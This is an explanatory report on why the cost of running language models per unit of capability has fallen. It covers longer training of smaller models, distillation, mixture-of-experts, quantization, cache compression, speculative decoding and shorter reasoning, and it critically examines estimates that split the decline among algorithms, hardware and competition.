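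Chatbot Arena offers some evidence that small models also match larger ones in everyday conversation. Voters there ask their own questions, so developers have no fixed set to train on, yet the price of matching GPT-4 fell faster there than on MMLU. But cheap models are not always small, and voters may prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one.

Claims that the size needed to match earlier models falls tenfold each year are wrong for knowledge of obscure facts, at least for models without a search tool. A model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. If a model can hold 2 bits per parameter, it needs at least 50 billion parameters to store 100 billion bits of unrelated facts. Few uses require all those facts, so this minimum doesn't apply to models in general.

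The evidence is weakest for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Studies find that small and compressed models do worse on such work than their scores on short tests suggest, but these studies don't compare a recent small model with a frontier model from 2023. Reports from real use are mostly anecdotal. One commenter on the LessWrong analysis had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 for programming. The smaller model automated much of the boring work, and the close supervision it needed helped the commenter keep understanding the code. These are good reasons to use a small model, but they don't show that it matches the larger one.

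Denain suggested that below some number of parameters, models are probably "simply too small to have strong general agentic capabilities", no matter how developers distill them, but this remains a conjecture. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models could complete longer tasks, but they tested at most four sizes from each family and did not identify a threshold. R1's gain over DeepSeek-V3 also shows how much a model of a given size can improve with better training. To establish a minimum size, researchers would have to show that models below it keep failing at agentic work even as training methods improve.

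## Which technical changes made the same capability cheaper to run?

Developers have lowered the cost per token by building smaller models that score as well as larger ones, and by serving many more customers from the same chip. Since reasoning models became common, developers have also trained models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that together these changes cut costs about threefold a year. The savings from individual techniques can't all be multiplied together, because several techniques use the same idle capacity in the chips.

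### Smaller models trained for longer

DeepMind built Chinchilla in 2022 to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training computation, and settled on about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that this guidance holds up well. But the ratio does not account for the cost of running the model. A developer that expects many users can train a smaller model on more text until it reaches the same loss.

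Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked out how much more text that takes. They recovered 240 of DeepMind's training runs from a published chart and fitted this formula to them:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first number is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text.

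Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss penalty of 0.0815 for limited model size and 0.0752 for limited training data. Halving the parameters multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, raising it to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the data penalty has to fall to 0.0530, which requires 3.65 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many. Training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by 30%, but the smaller model needs half the arithmetic to process each token after training.

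| Parameters | Training tokens for equal loss | Tokens per parameter | Training computation | Arithmetic per token when running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| Below 10.7 billion | No amount is enough | – | – | – |

The second halving saves much less compute relative to the extra training it requires. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running the model takes two. On that basis, the 35-billion-parameter model saves enough compute to offset its extra training after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens for customers. Going on to 17.5 billion parameters takes another 66 trillion tokens to offset. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would reach the first point in under a month and the second in almost two years,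 by which time a better model would probably have replaced both.

The formula needed correcting because DeepMind's own fit had stopped too early, due to a badly chosen setting in the fitting software. With DeepMind's original constants, the same calculation gives 2.6 trillion tokens for the half-size model and 8% less training computation than Chinchilla used. The smaller model would then have been cheaper both to train and to run, which contradicts DeepMind's other evidence that Chinchilla was about the right size.

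*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that fitting the formula this way overstates the benefit of more text in very long training runs, so the second halving probably requires more than 29 trillion tokens. Its experiments confirmed that very small models could match larger ones trained at Chinchilla's ratio if given enough text. The very small models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

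Training on well over 20 tokens per parameter is now common, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Appenzeller names longer training as a major reason why, by late 2024, a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform the 175-billion-parameter model of three years earlier. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the formula, a model needs at least about 6 billion parameters to match GPT-3's loss, however long it is trained. If the formula is even roughly right, longer training can't be the whole reason, and developers must also have been getting more out of each training token.

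*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) found that some smaller models respond more slowly than larger ones, because speed also depends on a model's shape. A model has to run its layers one after another, so having many narrow layers slows it down.

### Distillation and better data

Distillation is one way to help a small model learn more from each token of training text. In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token. After "The capital of Australia is", that token is "Canberra". In distillation, a large model, called the teacher, supplies a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 90% for "Canberra" and 6% for "Sydney". The small model, called the student, adjusts its parameters to match these probabilities, so it also learns which wrong answers are plausible. When the teacher is a closed model, the student's developer usually has only the teacher's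 written answers to train on.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba used both methods on six small models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. Alibaba trained them first on text generated by larger Qwen3 models, and then on the probabilities that a teacher model with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters assigned to the small models' own answers.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning, both starting from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 10% on the 2024 AIME. With a form of distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the model passed 41% within 150 training updates. With reinforcement learning alone, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for right answers, it reached about 25% after 150 updates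 and 35% after 240.

However, the teacher had already received 105 reinforcement learning updates on this kind of task. If the compute needed for an update is proportional to a model's size, those updates took as much compute as about 500 updates of the student, so distillation used less compute only for someone who already had the teacher.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion about the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training if the teacher already existed or would serve many students, and if the student's training budget was not too large. Ordinary training was better for a single student whose teacher also had to be trained. With enough text and computation, ordinary training always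 caught up, so distillation makes a good small model cheaper to train but does not lower the loss it can eventually reach. Beyond some point, improving the teacher made the student worse because the student could no longer imitate it.

Running the teacher costs money too. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, gives this as one reason for avoiding distillation. For the model to learn from DeepSeek's R1 while writing its own answers, it would have needed at least one extra eight-chip server to run R1. Instead, the model was trained with reinforcement learning on a single server for about $26,000.

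Better training data also reduces the size a model needs, though its effect is harder to isolate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares a new small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the company's earlier, much larger V4-Pro, both before the final stages of training. The small model scored 74.1% on MMLU-Pro and 79.4% on HumanEval's programming exercises, compared with 73.5% and 76.8% for V4-Pro. DeepSeek attributes much of the improvement to data. For example, it removed machine-written text that added little new information and had experts in each field help judge quality.

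DeepSeek's claim of equal performance with a third of the parameters overstates both the reduction in size and the performance. The count of 552 billion leaves out another 196 billion parameters in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, and with those included the new model is nearly half the size of V4-Pro. It also scored 42.3% on a set of short factual questions, compared with V4-Pro's 55.2%, as one would expect if storing facts takes parameters. The saving did not come from more computation in training. The new model was trained on 45 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, but the new model has a third of the active parameters, so its main training run needed less than half the arithmetic.

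### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores each expert for the current token and uses the scores to choose which experts process it. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by score. In each layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the router chooses six of 384 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%, for each token.

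The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) allows a fairly close comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models, because Google trained both in the same family. The mixture-of-experts model has 26 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, and the largest dense model has 31 billion.

| Model | Active parameters | Memory for parameters at 16 bits | GPQA Diamond | Terminal Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
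| Gemma 4 31B, dense | 31 billion | 64 GB | 84.3% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 26B, mixture of experts | 3.8 billion | 52 GB | 82.3% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 12B, dense | 12 billion | 24 GB | 78.8% | 18% |

On the science exam, the mixture-of-experts model scored within two points of the large dense model while doing about an eighth of the arithmetic. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests models on long computer tasks, it scored less than half as high as the large dense model and below the 12-billion-parameter model. The mixture-of-experts model also needs more than 80% as much memory as the large dense model.

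Serving many users at once reduces the saving further, because their tokens go to different experts. Suppose the six experts for each token are chosen at random from 384. A server that generates one token at a time reads only 1.6% of the experts from memory, but one that serves 32 users at once reads about 40%, and one that serves 256 reads 98%.

The server can share each read of nearly the whole model among more users, but it needs a great many of them because each expert handles only one token in 64. If a dense model needs 300 users to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, the experts need about 19,000. Providers therefore spread such models over many chips, which have to exchange data at every layer. DeepSeek wrote software that exchanges the data while the chips are calculating, and it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as software that alternated between the two.

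These overheads may explain a pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found among open-weight models in November 2025. Mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at moderate and high scores on GPQA Diamond, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. The researchers suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size. They also caution that the mixture-of-experts models in their data tend to be newer, so better training may account for part of the advantage.

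### Why memory limits the speed of writing

As in the Llama 2 70B example, a chip serving one user spends nearly all its time reading parameters from memory, and batching lets many users share each read. For each new token, the chip also reads the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Unlike the parameters, the cache is separate for each user.

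Gemma 4 31B's parameters take up 64 GB at 16 bits each, and its cache for a 32,000-token conversation takes up 1.1 GB. Suppose the model runs on a chip with 80 GB of memory that is as fast as the one in the Llama example. With one user, the chip reads both the parameters and the cache for each token, 65.1 GB in total. The reading takes 21.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds.

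If 14 people use the model at once, the chip reads the parameters once and each person's cache, 79.4 GB in all. That takes 26.5 milliseconds and produces 14 tokens, or one every 1.9 milliseconds. The cost per token is less than an eleventh of what it is with one user, and each user waits only a fifth longer. But the memory is full, so a fifteenth user's cache won't fit, and the arithmetic units are still almost idle.

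| Parameters | Cache per user | Users that fit | Time per step | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB | 1.1 GB | 1 (no batching) | 21.7 ms | 21.7 ms |
| 64 GB | 1.1 GB | 14 | 26.5 ms | 1.9 ms |
| 19.2 GB | 1.1 GB | 55 | 26.6 ms | 0.48 ms |
| 19.2 GB | 0.55 GB | 110 | 26.6 ms | 0.24 ms |

The third row uses Google's compressed version of the same model, and the fourth assumes a cache half as large. In both cases the saving comes from fitting more users on the chip. Even with 110 users, the basic arithmetic takes less than 8 milliseconds of each step.

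### Fewer bits per number

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a few values, such as the 16 that 4 bits can represent, and stores a shared scale for each small block of parameters. This shrinks Gemma 4 31B from 64 GB to 19.2 GB. In the example above, it lets almost four times as many people use the chip.

Rounding a finished model's parameters, known as quantization, introduces errors. Google therefore simulated the rounding during additional training so that the parameters could adjust to it, and reports minimal loss of quality. However, Dong and colleagues found with multi-step tasks that quantization can do more harm than short tests show.

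The cache consists of numbers too, and *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes compressing it as complementary to compressing the parameters. Errors in the cache can be more troublesome, because the model rereads the same numbers for every later token and the errors may build up.

Using fewer bits per number reduces memory use more reliably than it speeds up arithmetic. DeepSeek stores the weights of V4's experts in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit inputs, and existing chips do this no faster than they multiply 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could make the 4-bit by 8-bit calculation a third more efficient.

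### Smaller caches and sparse attention

In a long conversation, the cache can take more memory than the user's share of the model. Reading the cache also takes time, because a standard model compares each new token with every earlier one. This comparison, called attention, takes more computation per token as the text gets longer.

V4 reduces both arithmetic and cache size by alternating two kinds of layer. The first kind merges the cache entries of every few tokens into one. A small component called an indexer scores the merged entries against the new token, and the layer reads only the highest-scoring ones, which is called sparse attention. The second kind merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, since these usually matter most for the next word. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 27% as much arithmetic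 per token as its predecessor V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters.

V4.1-Flash goes further by letting layers share a cache. Of its 40 layers, 38 attend to the whole text, but only four of those keep their own cache. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry, so the model stores 2.5 entries per token instead of 38. DeepSeek also stores most of the cache at 4 bits instead of 8. With these changes, the cache takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what V4-Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A text of 32,000 tokens therefore takes 28 megabytes, compared with 12 gigabytes for the first model.

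Because each layer attends to at most 512 selected entries plus the last 128 tokens, the arithmetic per new token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. V4.1-Flash also processes most of a prompt with only the first half of its layers, which nearly halves the computation needed for input. This matters most for agents, which process far more input than they generate.

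DeepSeek measured little or no loss of quality from these shortcuts, but it acknowledges that the indexer may pick the wrong entries in untested situations. On a long-document benchmark, the untuned V4.1-Flash scored 45.2%, about the same as V4-Flash and six points below V4-Pro.

### Speculative decoding

A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory could check several tokens in the time it takes to write one. In speculative decoding, a small and fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. It accepts each drafted token with probability

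min(1, p / q)

where p is the probability that the large model gives the token and q the probability that the small one gave it. If the small model gave a word 50% and the large one gives it 40%, the large model accepts it four times out of five. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies a token of its own. This rule leaves the probabilities of the final text exactly as they would have been if the large model had written everything, so quality does not suffer.

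If each drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance, a draft of n tokens yields on average

(1 − a^(n+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens per pass, including the one that the large model adds. With five drafted tokens, that is 3.7 when a is 80% and 2.0 when a is 50%. Predictable text gains the most. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, measured 6.1 tokens per pass on grade-school mathematics and 3.3 to 3.6 in conversation, with drafts of seven tokens for a small Qwen3 model.

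Checking drafted tokens adds almost no cost only while the server's arithmetic units are idle. On a server that is already using all its arithmetic units, checking six positions to gain two tokens would triple the cost of each token. DeepSeek had drafted only one token at a time in its public service because longer drafts of a fixed length reduced the total output of its busy servers. The new system estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and checks fewer of them as traffic increases. At a moderate speed for each user, it raised the output of DeepSeek's servers by 51% to 52%, which cuts the cost per token by about a third. With total output unchanged, each user's text appeared 57% to 85% faster.

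### Shorter reasoning

The techniques described so far make each token cheaper. A developer can also train a reasoning model to use fewer of them. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for a correct answer, and long reasoning can become a habit because nothing discourages it. DeepSeek subtracts a penalty from V4.1-Flash's reward:

penalty = min(C, k × reasoning tokens / reference length)

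C is a cap, and k depends on how much effort the user wants, given as a number from 1 to 100 in the model's instructions. A higher number makes k smaller.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and low effort carries a penalty of 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens. Another 4,000 tokens of reasoning then reduce the score by 0.2 points, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. If the penalty at high effort is a tenth as large, a gain of just over 2 percentage points is enough. The model therefore learns to stop early at low effort and to keep checking at high effort.

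Raising V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight difficult benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% but used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement came early, and the last step up to 100 made agents' work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for very little gain. Users who accept a slightly lower score can therefore save much of the cost without changing models.

A newer model can sometimes produce the same quality with fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and that a later OpenAI model matched an earlier one's score on FrontierMath with far fewer tokens.

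### Which savings multiply, and which can be made only once

Savings multiply when they affect different parts of the cost. If a model with half the parameters also needs half the tokens, each answer takes a quarter of the arithmetic. In the Gemma example, compressing the parameters allows 55 users instead of 14, and shrinking the cache doubles that to 110.

Smaller models often reason at greater length, which can offset the savings from their size. Google says its smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, the previous generation's largest, with a tenth of the parameters. It scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, against 42.4% for the older model. But the small model reasons at length before answering, while Gemma 3 had no reasoning mode. The small model uses about a twelfth of the arithmetic per token, so if its answers were twelve times as long, it would use about as much arithmetic in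 total as the older model.

The gains from batching and speculative decoding overlap because both use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Cheng and colleagues got their gains on servers where limits on cache memory, among other factors, kept batches small. A smaller cache makes room for more users, which on a busy server should leave less idle capacity for checking drafts. The gains from longer training, better data and distillation also overlap. All three help a small model reach a given score, and the fewer parameters it has, the less room it has for further improvement. Published gains are also measured from different baselines. DeepSeek's 51% is measured against a system that already drafted one token, so multiplying it by another group's figure for speculative decoding would count part of the gain twice.

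Several of the largest savings are hard to repeat. A provider can switch only once from serving one user at a time to serving as many as the chip can handle. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model about four times smaller, and another fourfold cut would leave one bit per parameter. The benefit shrinks even before that point. In the Gemma example, halving the parameters from 19.2 GB would make room for 64 users instead of 55, a gain of only 16%, because the caches already fill most of the memory. Shrinking the caches likewise helps less once the parameters take up nearly all the memory.

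Better data and distillation can keep reducing costs for longer, because developers can use each new frontier model to train the next generation of small ones. DeepSeek used more than 40 teacher models in the last stage of training V4.1-Flash. New frontier models will be available as teachers only as long as someone keeps paying to train large models.

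## How much of the fall is due to algorithms, hardware and competition?

A company that sells access to a model can lower its price because the model or its serving software has improved, because chips have become cheaper, or because competitors have forced it to accept a thinner margin. The cause matters for predicting future prices, because margins can shrink only until the price reaches cost, while technical progress may continue for longer.

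Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes and concluded that algorithms contributed most, cutting the cost of a given benchmark score about threefold a year. That is a reasonable estimate for the best-value open-weight models. But they attribute to algorithms whatever remains after two rough adjustments, and the estimate changes greatly depending on which models are included.

### Measuring the fall in cost

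Gundlach and colleagues used pages saved by the Internet Archive to collect token prices that Artificial Analysis published between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they took the lowest price any provider offered. They combined these prices with token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs to calculate the cost of each test.

The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models, and the smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, has 21 prices for 19 models. When a model's price fell, the new price became a separate observation. The samples leave out price increases, which mostly happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model.

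The regression is

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t + error

where s is the share of questions the model got right and t is the time in years. β₁ allows for better models costing more, and β₂ is the rate at which cost changes at a given score. The annual reduction factor is e^(−β₂). For GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67 and the factor is 5.3, so a model with the same score costs about 19% as much a year later.

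In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues kept only models on the price-performance frontier, dropping any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. They also ran the regression on open-weight models alone.

| Benchmark | Frontier models included | Observations | Annual reduction factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
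| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 35 | 4.6 | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| AIME | All | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| AIME | Open-weight | 30 | 4.7 | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The result for SWE-bench Verified is too uncertain to show that costs fell. A factor of 0.7 would mean costs rose by almost half each year. Almost all the models with scores on that benchmark were closed, so there is no open-weight estimate.

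Even the other intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats every observation as independent when several of them can be prices of the same model.

A single rate also doesn't show how much the decline differs between strong and weak models. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Roodman and Bye similarly found that costs fell fastest for scores that models had only recently reached.

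### Dividing the fall into three parts

Gundlach and colleagues expect open-weight prices to stay close to cost, so they treat the fall in those prices as the result of technical progress, which includes both better algorithms and better chips. If prices for models in general fall faster, they attribute the difference to competition.

To separate algorithms from chips, they assume that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. That is a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. On GPQA Diamond, dividing the open-weight factor of 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for algorithms, and dividing 5.3 by 4.6 gives 1.16 for competition. The full decompositions are

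GPQA Diamond: 5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.16 (competition)

AIME: 11.7 ≈ 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition)

The three effects multiply together, so we use logarithms to express each one as a share of the total fall. On GPQA Diamond, algorithms account for 70% of the fall, hardware for 21% and competition for 9%. On AIME, the shares are 48%, 15% and 37%.

The two algorithm factors agree closely because the open-weight factors are almost equal and Gundlach and colleagues divide both by the same hardware figure. Even if that figure is exactly right, both algorithm factors are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME.

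The competition factor is even less certain because it is the ratio of two noisy estimates. If their errors were independent, its 90% interval would run from 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.8 to 8.2 on AIME. The samples overlap, so the true intervals are probably narrower, but we can't tell from these data whether competition played a small or large part.

In the paper's text, Gundlach and colleagues say they divide the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones. But their tables contain no separate rate for closed models, and the published factors match the rate for all models divided by the rate for open ones. If closed models became cheaper faster than open ones, using the closed-model rate instead of the rate for all models would probably give competition a larger share.

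### Are open-weight prices free of margin changes?

The method works even if hosts of open-weight models make a profit, as long as their percentage markup over costs stays constant. If every host always charged 50% more than its costs, prices would fall at the same rate as costs.

If hosts charged twice their costs in April 2024 and only their costs in November 2025, the shrinking margin would have reduced prices by a factor of 1.55 a year. On GPQA Diamond, the technical part of the open-weight fall would then be a factor of 3.0 a year instead of 4.6, and the algorithm factor would be 2.1 instead of 3.2. Unless some hosts later sold at a loss, the error is unlikely to be much larger than this, because Erdil found that hosts of Llama 3 appeared to charge less than twice the rent of the chips.

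Some hosts also charge more for faster answers, and developers often charge more for their own open-weight models than outside hosts do. In an earlier version of their work, posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues say they use the lowest price partly to avoid mistaking such differences for a trend. When a commenter questioned whether the lowest price equals cost, the researchers agreed that many providers still set prices with speed in mind, and said they knew of no data that would settle the question.

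Economies of scale are harder to separate from algorithmic progress. As demand grew, hosts could have run fuller batches on the same chips with the same software, and the saving would be counted as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that this affected the cheap hosts in their data much, but they did not measure it.

The competition factor has the opposite problem, because it could include technical progress. The prices of closed models may have fallen faster because their developers had better methods for making small reasoning models, rather than because their margins shrank. This is a real possibility on AIME, where the gap between all models and open ones is large. Gundlach and colleagues argue that open-weight models follow the frontier with a lag of a few months to a year, so the two should improve at about the same rate. This inference holds only if the lag stays constant.

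The best evidence offered that competition lowered prices is a sudden drop in the cost of scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, with no matching drop among open-weight models. A price cut explains this better than gradual technical progress does, although one very efficient closed model could also have caused it.

### What counts as an algorithm?

Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithmic progress" to mean all technical progress except better hardware. The term includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs, distillation and new serving software.

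An earlier version of the paper divides these improvements into those that reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given score, such as distillation and longer training, and those that reduce the cost of running each parameter, such as speculative decoding. Among high-scoring models, the cost per parameter fell fairly slowly, which suggests that much of the progress came from needing fewer active parameters.

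Some of that progress depended on extra spending. A developer who halves a model's size by training it on more text spends more on training, but a company that hosts the model for others doesn't have to recover that money, so its price reflects the smaller size but not the extra training cost. Likewise, a small model distilled from a frontier model benefits from the money spent on training the larger model.

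The threefold figure therefore measures how much cheaper it became to serve a model with a given score while the industry was spending more and more on training, so it doesn't show how quickly costs would fall from new ideas alone.

### What happens without the frontier restriction?

The choice of models matters more than any of these definitions. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the open-weight models in their data, the annual reduction factor on GPQA Diamond dropped from 4.6 to 1.2. The 90% interval, from 0.6 to 2.4, is consistent with either falling or rising costs. Their decomposition also gives very different results when repeated with all models.

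| Benchmark and sample | Total fall | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.43 | 1.16 |
| GPQA Diamond, all models | 3.8 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 3.1 |
| AIME, frontier | 11.7 | 3.3 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| AIME, all models | 7.0 | 1.9 | 1.43 | 2.6 |

Open-weight prices are probably a poor guide to technical progress when the sample includes every model, which would explain why the second row seems to show that algorithms got slightly worse and that competition caused most of the fall. Developers release models for many purposes, such as research, speed or skill at other tasks, and many of these models are an expensive way to answer science questions. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar explanation.

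Restricting the sample to the frontier makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest way to reach a score, but it also makes the fall look steeper. An expensive model from early in the period can stay in the sample because it has few predecessors, while a model from late 2025 stays only if no model released since April 2024 beats it. The filter therefore removes a larger number of expensive models from the end of the period than from the beginning.

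The two samples measure different things. The threefold rate applies to the cheapest models for a given score, so it doesn't mean that a typical new open-weight model needs a third as much computing as last year's typical model with the same score.

### How much cheaper did chips become?

Gundlach and colleagues took their hardware figure from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, but they seem to have misread it as a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given performance. If performance per dollar rises 30%, that cost falls by 23% (1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77). Epoch AI, which published Rahman's analysis, also describes leading chips as becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. With a hardware factor of 1.3 instead of 1.43, the algorithm factor rises to 3.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.6 on AIME.

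Thirty percent a year is consistent with an earlier Epoch AI study of a longer period, which found that the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, or 32% a year. Speed alone grew faster, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that better performance has generally come with higher prices and greater energy use.

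More recent data show a faster rise. In 2026, Epoch AI used sales and prices for 24 types of chip to estimate the performance per dollar of all the AI chips companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

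| Hardware factor | Basis | Algorithms, GPQA Diamond | Algorithms, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Rahman's 30% gain | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1.43 | Gundlach and colleagues' reading | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1.49 | Average growth for chips bought from 2023 to 2025 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.91 | Chips bought in 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The last row overlaps most with the period of the price data, but it probably overstates the saving. Hosts keep using old chips after they buy new ones, so the average chip in use improves later than the average chip on order. Epoch AI's figures also use the chips' theoretical top speeds, and they price Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

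Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of a chip's value for inference, which often depends more on memory. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduces an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, found that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

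Both totals describe the same chips at the same cost, so capacity per dollar rose about 1.8 times as much by the inference measure as by the arithmetic one. If that had also been true in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, the hardware factor would rise from 1.49 to 2.6, and the algorithm factor would fall to about 1.8. This is only an illustration, because Li's estimate covers a later year and a particular kind of work, but it shows that hardware may have contributed almost as much as algorithms, or even more.

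### What rental prices did in 2025 and 2026

Many hosts rent their chips, so their costs depend directly on rents rather than purchase prices, and rents can change much faster. In June 2025, Amazon cut its list price for renting machines with Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip before Blackwell, by about 44%, or a factor of 1.8. However, one company's list price may be a poor guide to what most hosts paid.

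GPU rental prices rose in 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on September 7, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier, and attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips. The cloud company Nebius then raised its prices for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21%, starting October 1, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

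Demand seems to be the underlying cause. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of inference compute.

The size of the increase is uncertain because measures of rent differ. In mid-October, an index of transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing a transaction price from one month with an advertised price from another could show a large rise or fall that never happened.

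Newer chips are also less of a bargain to rent than to buy. On paper, a Blackwell B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100. But it rented for 2.1 times as much on Ornn in September, at $6.75 an hour, so customers got only about 10% more arithmetic per dollar. At Epoch AI's purchase prices, the GB200, a version of the same generation, provides 76% more arithmetic per dollar than the H100. During a shortage, the owners of new chips can keep much of the benefit.

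A decomposition based on rents would therefore give a different hardware factor in almost every period. The factor might have been well above 1.43 in 2025 and was probably below 1 in the autumn of 2026, meaning hardware was making tokens more expensive. The 1.43 is better understood as a long-run average than as a measurement of what hosts saved between April 2024 and November 2025.

### Accuracy per watt

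Gundlach and colleagues support their threefold estimate with a study of energy use. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured how well small models run on local chips, such as those in a laptop or workstation. Their main measure is

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

The study used about a million questions, half of them from real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared one pairing of model and chip for each year.

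| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

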